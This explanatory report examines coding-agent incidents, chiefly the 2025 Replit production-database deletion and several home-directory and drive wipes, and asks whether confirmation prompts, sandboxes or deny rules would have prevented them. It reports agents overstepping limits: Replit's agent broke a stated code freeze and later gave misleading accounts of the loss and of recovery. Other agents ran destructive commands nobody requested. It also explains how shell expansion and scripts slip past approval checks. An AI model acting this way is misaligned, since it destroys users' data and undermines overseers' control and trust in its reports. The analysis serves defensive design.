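# Coding agents that destroyed data or production systems under auto-approval

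## What auto-approval allows, and what a confirmation floor would add

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, write code and run commands to meet a user's goal. Widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, Google's Antigravity and the agent in Replit, a cloud development environment. Most of these products can ask a person for approval before running a command. Most also offer auto-approval, a setting or product design that lets commands run without a person approving each one. Since mid-2025, users and companies have reported agents that deleted databases in production (the live system customers use), emptied home directories and whole drives, or took services offline, usually under some form of auto-approval.

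One possible remedy is a confirmation floor, a short list of actions for which the agent must get a person's confirmation even after the user has granted blanket approval. Whether a floor would have prevented a given loss depends mostly on how the agent's commands reach the machine and what information is available to the check at that point.

### From a proposed command to a running one

The model produces only text, so it cannot delete anything by itself. The program that runs the model sends it the user's request, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model replies with prose or with a structured request that contains, for example, a shell command to run. The program checks the request against its settings, then runs the command, refuses it, or prompts the user for approval. If the command runs, the program adds the output to the conversation and calls the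 model again, repeating this cycle until the task ends.

Once a command starts, the operating system treats it as the user's own. The Japanese technology site @IT, drawing on a series by the container company Docker about agent accidents, reported in October 2026 that an agent has the same file permissions as the person who started it and inherits that person's cloud credentials, database connections and tokens. Tokens are secret strings that let anyone who holds them act on an account through a provider's programming interface. An agent started to fix a small bug can therefore delete anything the developer could delete, on the laptop or on a provider's servers, unless something else restrains it.

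A check that runs before a command relies mainly on the command's text. `rm -rf build` names its target, but `python tidy.py` names only a script, and any deletion is inside the file. Shell variables cause a similar problem, because `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes from the root of the filesystem if the variable is empty. Claude Code treats this pattern specially for that reason, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

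### Permission modes

Under per-command approval, a person answers a prompt for each action that could change something. This was Claude Code's default when Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026. Every file write and shell command needed approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user. It also reports that frustrated users switch the checks off, approve commands they do not understand, or write approval rules that are far too broad. For example, a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command that begins with `python`.

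Bypass mode is the form of auto-approval that removes nearly all checks. Users turn it on with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` in Claude Code and `--yolo` in Codex. Anthropic tells users to keep it to containers and virtual machines, where a mistake cannot damage the host. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Anthropic published these numbers to justify a change of default, and the 25% counts sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Anthropic also does not separate sessions inside a container, where bypass mode is a reasonable choice, from sessions on an ordinary laptop.

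Auto-approval also extends well beyond bypass mode. In the same data, 5% of active command-line users had a standing rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that allowed interpreters such as Python or Node, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice to allowing any shell command.

With automatic review, a second model checks actions before they run and can block them. Anthropic released its version, auto mode, as a preview in March 2026 and made it the starting mode on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. By December, Anthropic's interactive terminal and VS Code sessions generally started in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onwards. Cursor made its version, Auto-review, the recommended default on 29 May 2026, a week after it deprecated the setting that required approval every time. Most of the incidents in the following sections predate these changes, so the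 products' current defaults may differ from those the victims had.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a command can reach. It can be combined with any of the modes above. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask first. By default in May 2026, Codex could edit files and run commands inside the working directory without a prompt, with network access off, and needed approval to go beyond these limits.

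Hosted agents run on a machine that the vendor supplies. Cursor's Cloud Agents each have a dedicated machine and never ask for approval, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. This protects the user's laptop but not a database whose password the agent holds. OpenAI partly addresses this in the cloud version of Codex by removing configured secrets before the agent starts work and keeping the agent offline by default. Replit's agent also runs in the vendor's environment, and in the best-known case, from 2025, it could reach the live database of the product it was building.

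In Antigravity, the relevant setting is Turbo. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept*, a third-party guide that its publisher checked against Google's documentation in October 2026, describes it as a preset with no sandbox, unrestricted commands and access to the full filesystem. In March 2026, Turbo was a narrower setting for terminal commands, which ran everything except commands on a list of forbidden ones. In a mid-2026 forum thread, *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, the user x43 complained that prompts kept appearing whatever settings they changed.

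| Product and setting | As described in | What runs without a person's yes | Limit on reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | September 2026 | Reading files | The user's own rights, unless the user adds a sandbox |
| Claude Code, auto mode | September 2026 | Reads, edits in the working directory, and whatever the reviewer passes | Same |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | September 2026 | Everything except a short list | Same |
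| Codex, Auto preset | May 2026 | Reads, edits and commands in the working directory | Sandbox, no network |
| Codex, Full Access (`--yolo`) | May 2026 | Everything | None |
| Cursor, Auto-review | November 2026 | Allowlisted calls, sandboxed commands, and whatever the reviewer passes | Sandbox where possible |
| Cursor, Run Everything | November 2026 | Every tool call, unless a separate protection applies | None |
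| Cursor, Cloud Agents | November 2026 | Everything | A dedicated machine |
| Antigravity, Turbo | October 2026 | Everything that no deny or ask rule matches | None |

### Floors that already exist

The "short list" of removals that prompt the user in Claude Code's bypass mode is the closest thing to a confirmation floor in a major product, and Anthropic changed it during 2026. In May the mode still asked for confirmation before removing the filesystem root or the home directory. Anthropic called this prompt a circuit breaker against model error. By September the list of "critical paths" also included any top-level directory, Windows drive roots, and the working directory and its parents. By December users could turn the prompt off. In auto mode, the automatic reviewer checks these removals instead of a person, so auto mode has no floor for them by the definition used here.

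Other vendors require confirmation for different actions. Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists a handful of the data company's agent tools that are exempt from auto-approval whatever the user or administrator has chosen, including clipboard reads and code execution in a live web page. The terminal program Warp prompts the user before running listed commands even when the user has chosen "Always allow", though another option skips the list for the current task. Cursor has a protection that stops the agent from deleting files automatically. Codex requires approval for calls to connected tools labeled "destructive", but this works only if the tool's maker has applied the label, and a plain web request that deletes something has no label.

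A confirmation floor can keep an unattended agent from finishing its work, because nobody is there to answer the prompt. Snowflake warns that an overnight automation will stall if it reaches a prompt, but considers that safer than letting it continue. When Claude Code runs without an interactive session, it rejects the few calls that would still have required confirmation.

### Four questions for each case

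To judge whether a floor would have prevented a loss, the following sections put the same four questions to each case:

- Could a check have intercepted the action before it took effect?
- Could it have recognised the danger from what it could see?
- Would a person have been shown what was at stake?
- Would that person have refused?

The loss counts as preventable only if all four answers are yes. In an invented example, a developer who maintains an online shop is short of disk space, so she starts an agent in bypass mode and asks it to delete old build output. The agent proposes `rm -rf shop/uploads`. That folder holds the only copies of 4,000 photographs that customers have sent in.

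The surrounding program can easily intercept the command, because it receives the command as a string before anything runs. Whether it flags the command depends on what the vendor has listed as requiring confirmation. A floor that covers only the root, the home directory and whole drives would let the command through, because `shop/uploads` is an ordinary folder inside the project. A floor that stops every recursive deletion of files that predate the session and aren't in version control would catch it. That wider floor would also interrupt a lot of routine cleanup, and the more often it did, the closer it would come to the per-command approval that users were trying to escape.

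With the wider floor in place, a prompt that prints only the command would show the developer just a folder name. If the program first counted the files and added that none of them were under version control, she would probably refuse, because 4,000 photographs are clearly not the build output she asked the agent to delete. Her answer to the bare command is harder to guess, particularly late in a long session. A later section covers the evidence on what people do in that position.

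If the agent had instead written the deletion into `tidy.py` and proposed `python tidy.py`, the program could still have intercepted the command, but a rule that matches `rm` would not have flagged it. To catch the deletion, the program would have had to read the script or ask for confirmation before running any script.

### Instructions, sandboxes and backups

People often propose other safeguards along with a confirmation step, and these work at different points. Some of the victims had one or more of these other safeguards.

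An instruction is text in the conversation that the model usually follows but the surrounding program does not enforce. In the Replit case, according to @IT, the user told the agent eleven times in plain language to change nothing. Claude Code's automatic reviewer does treat a stated boundary as a reason to block an action, but Anthropic does not store the boundary as a rule. The reviewer rereads it from the transcript each time, so it can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks the matching action in every mode. Like a deny rule, a confirmation floor is applied by the program regardless of what the model concludes, but it lets the action go ahead once a person agrees.

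A sandbox limits damage without requiring confirmation, but it doesn't protect the files in the workspace, which the agent must be able to change to do its work. Codex's default sandbox would have blocked a command aimed at the home directory, but it would not have saved the shop's photographs if they were in the workspace. The same sandbox makes the project's `.git` folder read-only, so work the user had already committed would survive. A confirmation floor can cover both files inside the workspace and a production system that the agent has good reason to access.

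A backup turns a permanent loss into an interruption if it is recent and the credentials the agent used cannot delete it too, but it does not prevent the outage. The later sections record any reported recovery separately from prevention, because a lucky restore does not show whether a confirmation prompt would have worked.

### Where the cases come from

Most information about these events comes from affected users' posts on Reddit, X or a product's issue tracker, sometimes with screenshots or a log. Vendors have commented on some cases, and their statements can add facts that the user could not have known. Both vendors and angry customers have an interest in where the blame falls.

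Incident databases and press reports make a case easier to find but do not necessarily add a witness. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) concerns a user who reported that Antigravity had deleted his D: drive in November 2025. The editors created the entry four months later from the user's Reddit post and two press articles. It lists the companies and systems as "alleged" and notes that Google said it was aware of the report and investigating. The post, the articles and the entry all go back to one person, so they are not four independent sources. Docker's series, which sorts incidents from October 2024 to February 2026 into six categories, needs similar caution. Docker also has a commercial interest, since it sells software for isolating programs.

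Some victims also publish the agent's answer when asked why it acted as it did. These "confessions" are weak evidence of the cause. The model generates them as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation. The conversation includes the commands and their output, so the answer may correctly list what ran, and readers can check that list against the logs. But the conversation does not include a record of the computation that led to the command, so any motive in the answer, such as haste or panic, is a reconstruction that fits the conversation. A question that presumes guilt also makes an admission likely. Reasoning that the model wrote before the command is better evidence if the logs preserve it, although it can also misdescribe why the model chose that command.

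In a bug report on Google's developer forum, *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, a user complained that Antigravity had started changing code in the same turn in which it asked for permission. The user pasted in the agent's explanation that the system runs tool calls as soon as the model generates them. This may well be correct, but the model cannot observe timing inside Antigravity, so confirming it would take Google's logs or a reproducible test.

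The published cases also don't show how often these losses happen. Someone who loses a production database is more likely to post about it than someone who restores a folder from yesterday's backup, and a company may prefer to say nothing. Nobody outside the vendors knows how many sessions or commands ran without incident over the same period. The closest thing to a rate comes from Anthropic, which had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 for harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action as serious as damage to production that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic drew these sessions from a pool that its safety systems had already flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. The percentages therefore don't measure how likely an ordinary session is to end in a loss,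 and the comparison leaves out bypass mode.

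## The Replit deletion: a code freeze that existed only as an instruction

The best-known of these losses happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software startups. He was trying out Replit for "vibe coding", which means describing an application in ordinary language and having an agent write the code. He had told the agent to stop making changes, but it ran a database command that deleted the records in the app's live database. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not recover them.

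Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. Most of the other details come only from Lemkin, who posted screenshots of the agent's messages. Masad's statement, as quoted in the press, does not address those details.

### Nine days of building

Lemkin posted about the trial as it happened. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) traces it from a 12 July blog entry, in which he described building a prototype in a few hours. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. In three and a half days he had run up $607.70 in charges beyond his $25 monthly plan, and he expected to pay about $8,000 a month at that pace. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*.

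The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company passage quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Shortly before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent had spent a whole day covering up bugs with invented data and reports. He also accused it of lying about a unit test, an automatic check on one piece of the code.

News reports give two directives that show how his freeze was worded. One, in `replit.md`, a file of standing instructions for the agent, read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to the agent's message in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reported that the other told the agent to show all proposed changes before implementing them. Fortune's *AI coding tool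 Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes the result as a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to production systems.

On 18 July, the ninth day, the agent told Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in but that the database now appeared empty. He posted that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted it between sessions. He then asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission, and it said yes. In the messages transcribed in PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, the agent said the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies were lost. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* gives the same figures, possibly from the same screenshots.

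Lemkin also asked about a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state. The agent replied that the deletion was irreversible because its command had dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked after all. Replit had offered the feature for about two months. Neon, the company that hosted Replit's development databases at the time, described each saved version as a snapshot of both the code and the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide also explained that a rollback undoes database changes.

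SaaStr says the agent gave the wrong answer because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. That is plausible, since models often answer questions about a feature even when they have been given no text about it. SaaStr adds that the false information nearly prevented the recovery. If it had, the bad advice could have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

The damage was small. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) puts it at about 100 hours and no revenue, because the app was not yet in commercial use. Even 100 hours may be too high, since SaaStr gives that figure as the time it had spent building before the deletion, and the rollback recovered the data. Lemkin said the same accident might have been much worse two to four weeks later. The Stack doubts that "production" is the right word for an app he had put together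 so quickly to test a product, but Masad used the word too. On 20 July Masad called the deletion unacceptable. He also arranged a refund and promised a post-mortem.

### Disputed details

The agent reported running `npm run db:push`, which runs whatever command the project's settings store under the name `db:push`. In this project, that command evidently used Drizzle, a tool for managing a database's structure. A Drizzle push compares the tables described in the app's code with those in the database, then changes the database to match the code. The change can be harmless, such as adding a column, or it can delete a table and all its data.

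The agent's account of what happened next is not entirely consistent. It wrote that it had panicked on seeing an apparently empty database, and that it had considered the push safe because Drizzle reported "No changes detected". If the database looked empty before the push, then either something had already emptied it or the queries had failed to find records that were still there. And if Drizzle really had found no differences, the push should have had nothing to drop. An earlier command from the agent may have dropped the tables before the push, which would reconcile these statements. Masad's statement establishes that the agent deleted the data, and the push is the likely but unconfirmed means. Replit's logs could show which command deleted it.

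An agent's confession is weak evidence of what caused its actions, and several checkable claims in this one were wrong. The agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work, but the app was nine days old. It wrote that business operations were "completely down", but the app had no commercial users. When Lemkin asked it to score the severity of its actions out of 100, it gave 95, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. It also wrote that the loss was permanent, but a rollback reversed the damage by the next day.

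The value of a confirmation prompt also depends on whether Lemkin was at the keyboard when the command ran. In his first post, he supposed that the deletion happened between sessions, and Fast Company likewise wrote that he returned to the project and found the records gone. But the agent's message describes him objecting on the spot, with "No", "Stop" and "You didn't even ask". These accounts could both be true if the data vanished while he was away and the push ran after he came back. Tianzhou gives the time as 4:26 a.m., without a time zone. If that came from a server clock set to UTC, it was 9:26 p.m. in California, where Lemkin is based.

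Accounts also differ on what Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, but it was probably to obey the code freeze. The written account from SaaStr, Lemkin's own company, lists the eleven warnings under the freeze and connects them with unauthorized code changes. @IT reported it the same way. The Register quotes a video in which Lemkin said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". The quotation follows a sentence about a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created, so a reader would naturally take "this" to mean inventing people, but the order of those two sentences is the only support for that reading.

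Lemkin may have given some of the eleven warnings after the deletion. SaaStr refers to "active freeze periods" in the plural, and in the video Lemkin was looking back on a weekend that included a second attempt at a freeze.

The evidence for the alleged cover-up is weaker than the headlines suggest. SFist reported that the agent tried to hide the deletion by fabricating reports and user data, and SaaStr also described an attempt to conceal it. In The Register's chronology, though, Lemkin complained about fake data before the deletion, and that complaint concerned bugs. The remaining evidence is the agent's first message, which attributed the empty database to something that had happened since Lemkin's last login, and its wrong answer about the rollback. Both were misleading, but the agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked about it directly.

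### Why the freeze did not hold

A code freeze is a period, often just before a release, when nobody may change the code. Companies that take a freeze seriously usually enforce it by revoking permission to merge or deploy changes. Lemkin had no way to do this, so he wrote the freeze into the project's instructions and the chat.

The freeze order was one part of a long conversation that also held the user's earlier requests, the app's code and the output of recent queries. An order to change nothing makes a change less likely, but a message that the database is empty makes one more likely, because it looks like a fault to repair and the agent had spent nine days repairing faults on request. Capital letters and repetition may have strengthened the order a little, but they could not block a command once the model had produced it. It seems that no part of Replit's program checked the push command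 against the order, and SaaStr writes that enforcing a true freeze was impossible within Replit's architecture.

An administrator can instead enforce a freeze in the database by revoking the agent account's rights to write to tables or drop them. The database then rejects `DROP TABLE` with a permission error, regardless of the model's reasoning or how it words the command. Tianzhou draws the same distinction between a rule the model reads and a policy applied where the command executes. His employer, Bytebase, sells software that enforces such policies, so he has a commercial reason to stress this distinction, but the technical point is sound.

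This kind of freeze fails if the agent can find another password with wider rights. The agent also needs its own account, because if it shares one with the live app, withdrawing the agent's rights would stop customers from saving anything. The freeze has to cover the database as well. Many teams use "freeze" to mean a read-only code repository, but that would not have stopped the push, which did not need to change any source file.

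Lemkin tried the instruction again on 20 July, two days after the deletion. He posted that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze, and reported that the agent broke his latest one seconds after he posted this. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that running a unit test would not delete a database. A second lapse so soon after the first suggests that a written instruction was a weak restraint on this agent.

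He kept using the product anyway, and SFist reports that he later praised its "mega improvements". In a podcast summary that SaaStr published, he concluded that agents "cannot be left alone with production data".

### One database for building and for customers

The agent could reach live data during development because Replit by default gave each app a single database for both development and production. Replit acknowledged this when it announced a change to that setup, in a post whose opening lines appear on PulseAugur, a news aggregator. This differs from some later cases, in which a mistaken connection setting pointed the agent at the wrong database.

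Development and the live app shared one database because that made changes simpler, as Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. When a developer adds a column to a shared database, the live app can use it at once. With two databases, somebody has to make the same change again on the live one, in the right order and without damaging existing records. Replit sells to people who may never have written code, and they could easily get stuck on that second step. But sharing one database also meant that every experiment ran on customers' records.

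Lemkin had not known that the preview and development databases were the same. SaaStr takes some of the blame, writing that it never thought they would be. Professional developers routinely keep the two separate, and many would have checked. But Replit marketed itself as the safest place for vibe coding, so its customers could reasonably expect the platform to separate them.

### What Replit changed

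Masad posted on 20 July that Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. Soon afterwards, Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the feature was in beta. Replit offered it for new apps first and planned to extend it to all users.

According to *Development and production* in Replit's current documentation, the agent builds against the development database and can only read production data, through a read-only copy. Its work can still alter the production database when the user publishes the app, because Replit then applies changes in structure, such as a new column or a removed table. Replit first flags any change that could remove data, and it applies the changes only after the user approves them. The user can also test the app on a migrated copy of production beforehand.

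Under this arrangement, the July 2025 push would have emptied a development database and left the customer records alone. Publishing the app afterwards would probably have done no harm either. If the push had replaced the tables with empty ones of the same design, as the agent's description suggests, Replit would have found no structural change to apply, and an ordinary publish does not carry row deletions over to production. This is the only one of Replit's changes that would have protected the records without requiring the agent to obey an order or Lemkin to answer a prompt.

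The separation has gaps. Replit creates the production database when the user first publishes, so until then the only copy of the data may be in the database that the agent can change. An app can also use another company's database, which Replit's ban on modifying production would not obviously cover. If a user renames a table and fails to confirm the rename when publishing, Replit drops the data. Under the older system, an app copied from another kept using the original's database, and Replit did not shut those shared databases down until 8 June 2026.

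Masad presented Plan Mode, in which the user can discuss the project with the agent without starting any changes to the code, as the answer to complaints about the freeze. SaaStr welcomed it as a way to keep asking questions during a freeze, but doubted that it would enforce one. Whether such a mode can enforce a freeze depends largely on whether the program withholds the tools that change things or only tells the model not to use them. In December 2025 a Cursor user reported, in *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* (2025), that an agent had deleted files and killed running processes on remote machines, mostly while in Cursor's Plan Mode, and had continued after being told to run nothing. A reply on Cursor's forum called this a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforces its limits, although most of the detail comes from an incident report that the user had the agent write.

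Replit also made recovery easier. Masad advertised a one-click restore of the whole project, and Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* describes checkpoints that automatically save a project's entire state. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users on every plan can now restore the development database to a checkpoint. They can also restore the production database to an earlier moment, with seven days of history on the Core plan. SaaStr reports that the agent now has access to Replit's documentation, so it should give better answers about rollback. These changes might have let Lemkin recover his data within minutes, but they would not have prevented the deletion.

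### Whether a prompt would have saved the records

At least one other Replit customer lost data to database changes they hadn't requested. In the forum thread *Replit Agent*, the customer asked for a setting that would force the agent to get confirmation before changing a database.

Replit could certainly have intercepted the command, because it ran on Replit's own machines. That is true even if a command other than the push emptied the database, since Masad confirmed that the agent was responsible.

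Recognizing the danger would have been harder, because `npm run db:push` contains no word for deletion. The floors in today's major products mostly cover files and folders and would let it through. A sandbox would not have helped either. As Tianzhou notes, it can detect only a network connection to the database, which the agent needed for its work. But Replit supplied both the agent and the database, so it could have known that a push would alter tables behind a live app. It could have required approval for every push, but that would have interrupted Lemkin many times over nine days of building, mostly for harmless changes. Or it could have inspected the commands each push sent to the database and stopped only those that drop or empty a table. That would have interrupted him far less and still caught the deletion.

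The prompt might not have made the danger clear to Lemkin. SaaStr describes the project as vibe coding without a developer, and the bare command means little to someone who isn't one. A useful prompt would name the tables and count their rows. Replit's publishing step now flags changes that could remove data, so this kind of warning is feasible. But by the agent's own account, even a careful prompt could have been falsely reassuring. If the program generating it had relied on Drizzle's report, the prompt would have shown no pending changes. If an earlier command had already emptied the tables, it would have shown zero rows. The prompt would have warned Lemkin that the records of 1,206 executives were about to be deleted only if those records were still there and the program had counted them itself.

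Lemkin would probably have refused in either case. He had forbidden all changes and asked to see each one first, so he would have known from any prompt to alter the database that the agent was about to break the freeze. His reported reaction, "You didn't even ask", also suggests he would have refused. The quote comes from the agent's message, but it describes what he typed in the conversation, and he published the exchange himself. However, he believed the agent when it told him that rollback was impossible, so he might also have believed an assurance that the push was safe.

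If he was away from the keyboard, the prompt would have stayed open until he returned, and the delay would have done no harm because the project was under a freeze.

The loss does not count as preventable on the strict test, which needs four clear yeses, because nobody can show that the prompt would have told Lemkin what was at stake. But a floor that covered database changes would probably have saved the records. Most people who answer a prompt have to judge whether the command is dangerous, whereas Lemkin had already decided against any change and only needed to know that the agent was about to make one.

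## Delete commands aimed at the wrong folder

Unlike Lemkin, who had ordered Replit's agent to change nothing, most of the users in this section had asked for a deletion, such as clearing a cache, or had assigned a task that left temporary files behind. Their agents then ran ordinary delete commands that emptied the user's home directory or most of a drive.

### How a temporary folder turns into the home directory

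A shell edits a command before running it. It replaces variables with their values, turns a `~` at the start of a word into the path of the home directory, splits the line at spaces and removes the quotation marks. A deletion program such as `rm` receives only the result.

Suppose a developer's home directory is `/Users/mia`, and she asks an agent to test an installer that writes settings there. To protect her real settings, the agent creates `/tmp/fakehome` and points `HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's location, at that folder. After the installer runs, the agent proposes `rm -rf "$HOME"` to delete the test folder. The `-r` flag includes everything inside the folder, and `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts. But her agent, like many, starts a new shell for each command, so the change to `HOME` is lost. The new shell replaces `$HOME` with `/Users/mia`, and `rm` deletes her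 real files.

The proposed command contains no folder name for a check to detect. A reviewer that also reads the conversation might be more likely to approve it, because the last value it saw for `HOME` was a temporary folder. The mistake is obvious once the shell fills in the path and the command becomes `rm -rf /Users/mia`, but the shell then starts `rm` before anyone can look. The agent's program therefore has to either work out the path in advance, using the values the new shell will have, or reject the command until the agent writes the path out in full.

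A stray space can do the same damage. `rm -rf ~/old-build` deletes one folder, but `rm -rf ~/ old-build` gives `rm` two targets, and the first is the whole home directory.

On Windows, the usual cause is mishandled quotation marks. Agents there often work in PowerShell and call `cmd`, the older Windows command shell, to remove a folder. A typical line is `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"D:\work\tmp\""`. The backslash before each inner quotation mark is meant to keep that mark as part of the text. This works in many programming languages, but PowerShell uses a backtick instead, as Notebookcheck explained in its report on one such accident. PowerShell therefore ends the quoted text at the first inner mark. `cmd` receives `rmdir /s /q \`, with the folder's path split off, and Windows reads the lone backslash as the root of the current drive.

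In February 2026, a delete command aimed at the wrong folder emptied the F: drive of a user who had asked Codex for a script to remove Python's cache folders. The user lost project files and Docker data, according to Gizmochina's *single character in ai generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026).

Cursor users on Windows have reported the same failure several times. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user with auto-run on asked the agent to move a project folder to the D: drive. The move worked, but when the agent then tried to delete the empty original folder, it deleted about 200 GB from C:. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, the user typed only "sync", and the deletion began when the agent tried to fix a permission problem. In *Agent wiped D*, the user asked the agent to delete some downloads.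 The first attempt failed because one of the programs was still running, and the second removed about 80 GB, including part of Cursor.

These are first-hand complaints, but Cursor described the same quoting problem in a reply in the thread *Cursor wiped out my hard disk*. The reply acknowledged "this class of bug" and added that Cursor had no sandbox on Windows. It gave no date for a fix.

### The question that the tools already ask

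Command-line tools have had their own confirmations for decades. On Windows, `rmdir /s` displays the target and the prompt "Are you sure (Y/N)?" unless the command includes `/q` (quiet). PowerShell's `Remove-Item` prompts before deleting a non-empty folder unless the command includes `-Recurse`. On most Linux systems, `rm` will not delete the root of the filesystem unless the command includes `--no-preserve-root`.

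Agents, like people who write scripts, routinely add flags that skip confirmation prompts. Without them, a command started by an agent's program could hang because there may be nobody to press a key. These flags therefore have a legitimate purpose in most commands, and a check that treated every `/q` or `-f` as a warning sign would interrupt constantly.

The delete command's own confirmation prompt comes at a better time than the agent program's, because the shell has already filled in the path. Without `/q`, a misdirected `rmdir` would have printed the drive it was about to empty, or at least a lone backslash where the user expected a folder name. Even a check at this stage can still miss dangerous commands. The Linux rule blocks `rm -rf /` but allows `rm -rf /*`, because the shell has already replaced the asterisk with a list of folders, none of which is the root.

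### Antigravity and the D: drive

On 27 November 2025, according to the AI Incident Database, Google's Antigravity ran `rmdir /s /q d:\` on the computer of a user known as Tassos M. The user, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, was building a program with the agent for rating photographs and sorting them into folders by rating, according to a Register article quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive*. The agent was clearing the project's cache, and Turbo mode let it run the command without asking him.

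When Tassos asked whether he had ever given permission to delete everything on the drive, the agent replied that he had not and that its command appeared to have targeted the root of D: instead of the project folder. This matches the reported command but does not explain why the rest of the path was missing. The quoting failure would explain it, though nobody has shown that it happened here.

The `/q` switch suppressed Windows' confirmation prompt, but it did not make the files unrecoverable. `rmdir` bypasses the Recycle Bin, a feature of the Windows desktop, with or without the prompt, so answering yes would have deleted the same files just as permanently. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* attributed the loss of recovery to the switch. Later accounts of such deletions often mention that the files bypassed the Recycle Bin, which is correct,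 but `/q` was not the reason.

Tassos tried the recovery program Recuva, but it could not restore his media files. Most of what he lost was already on another drive, so the lasting damage was smaller than one would think from the headlines. He accepted some of the blame for trusting the tool, but argued that Google was also to blame for building a system with no guardrails against obviously dangerous commands. Apart from Google's acknowledgement of the report, the only source for the account is Tassos, who published a video of the agent's console.

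A second Antigravity report, from July 2026, remains unverified. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user wrote that an agent had emptied the C: drive of a Windows 11 laptop after being told to delete the working folders from that session. The agent's message, as pasted by the user, gives the command as `rmdir /s /q \`, which is what the quoting failure produces. The user first blames automatic execution, but later describes a tool that asked for permission so often that they kept clicking "approve". If the user approved this command, the case is about how people answer prompts, not about auto-approval. The user also described decades of files as unrecoverable, but later recovered most of the work from cloud storage.

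### Claude Code and three home directories

In December 2025, the Reddit user LovesWorkin asked Claude Code to clean up an old code repository on a Mac. The agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, according to TrueFoundry's *claude code dangerously skip permissions*. The first three targets are project folders, and the fourth is the home directory.

Within seconds the user lost the desktop, documents, family photographs and the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. @IT's *AIが「ホームディレクトリ全削除」 重要データ消失で相次ぐ悲劇*, which follows an account Docker published in June 2026, adds that Claude Code's own login was in the keychain, so the agent could no longer reach Anthropic's servers. Recovery software couldn't restore the files because modern solid-state drives clear deleted blocks. TrueFoundry presents the incident as a warning about bypass mode, but @IT's account doesn't give the permission setting.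 The setting matters for assigning blame, because a user asked to approve the command would have had to notice two characters at the end of it to catch the mistake.

@IT also describes two earlier reports from Claude Code's issue tracker. In November 2025, Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`, which the shell expanded to the user's home directory. Putting quotation marks around the `~` would have limited the deletion to the folder. In October, another developer lost every file he owned on a Linux system running inside Windows after Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the root directory. He had not used the bypass flag, and he reported that the permission system had failed to detect what the command would expand to. If he is right, per-command approval was on but missed the deletion because the check was applied to the text before expansion.

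Docker blames the architecture of coding agents, in which "nothing sits between the model's decision and the shell's execution". That is nearly true of bypass mode but too strong in general, because the agent's program receives every command before the shell does. Docker sells the remedy it proposes, which is to run the agent in a small virtual machine that does not contain the real home directory. This would have saved the files in all three cases, even if no check had recognized the commands as destructive.

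In an August 2026 case, the delete command contained the full path, so the shell had nothing to expand. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reported that a user had asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup on a Windows machine. The agent decided that it had put the backup in the wrong place and ran `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`. That is how a Unix-style shell on Windows writes `C:\Users\harih`, the folder that holds all of the user's files. Tom's Hardware suggests that the agent took the unfamiliar spelling for a stray copy. A check that compared the path with `C:\Users\harih` letter by letter would have found no match.

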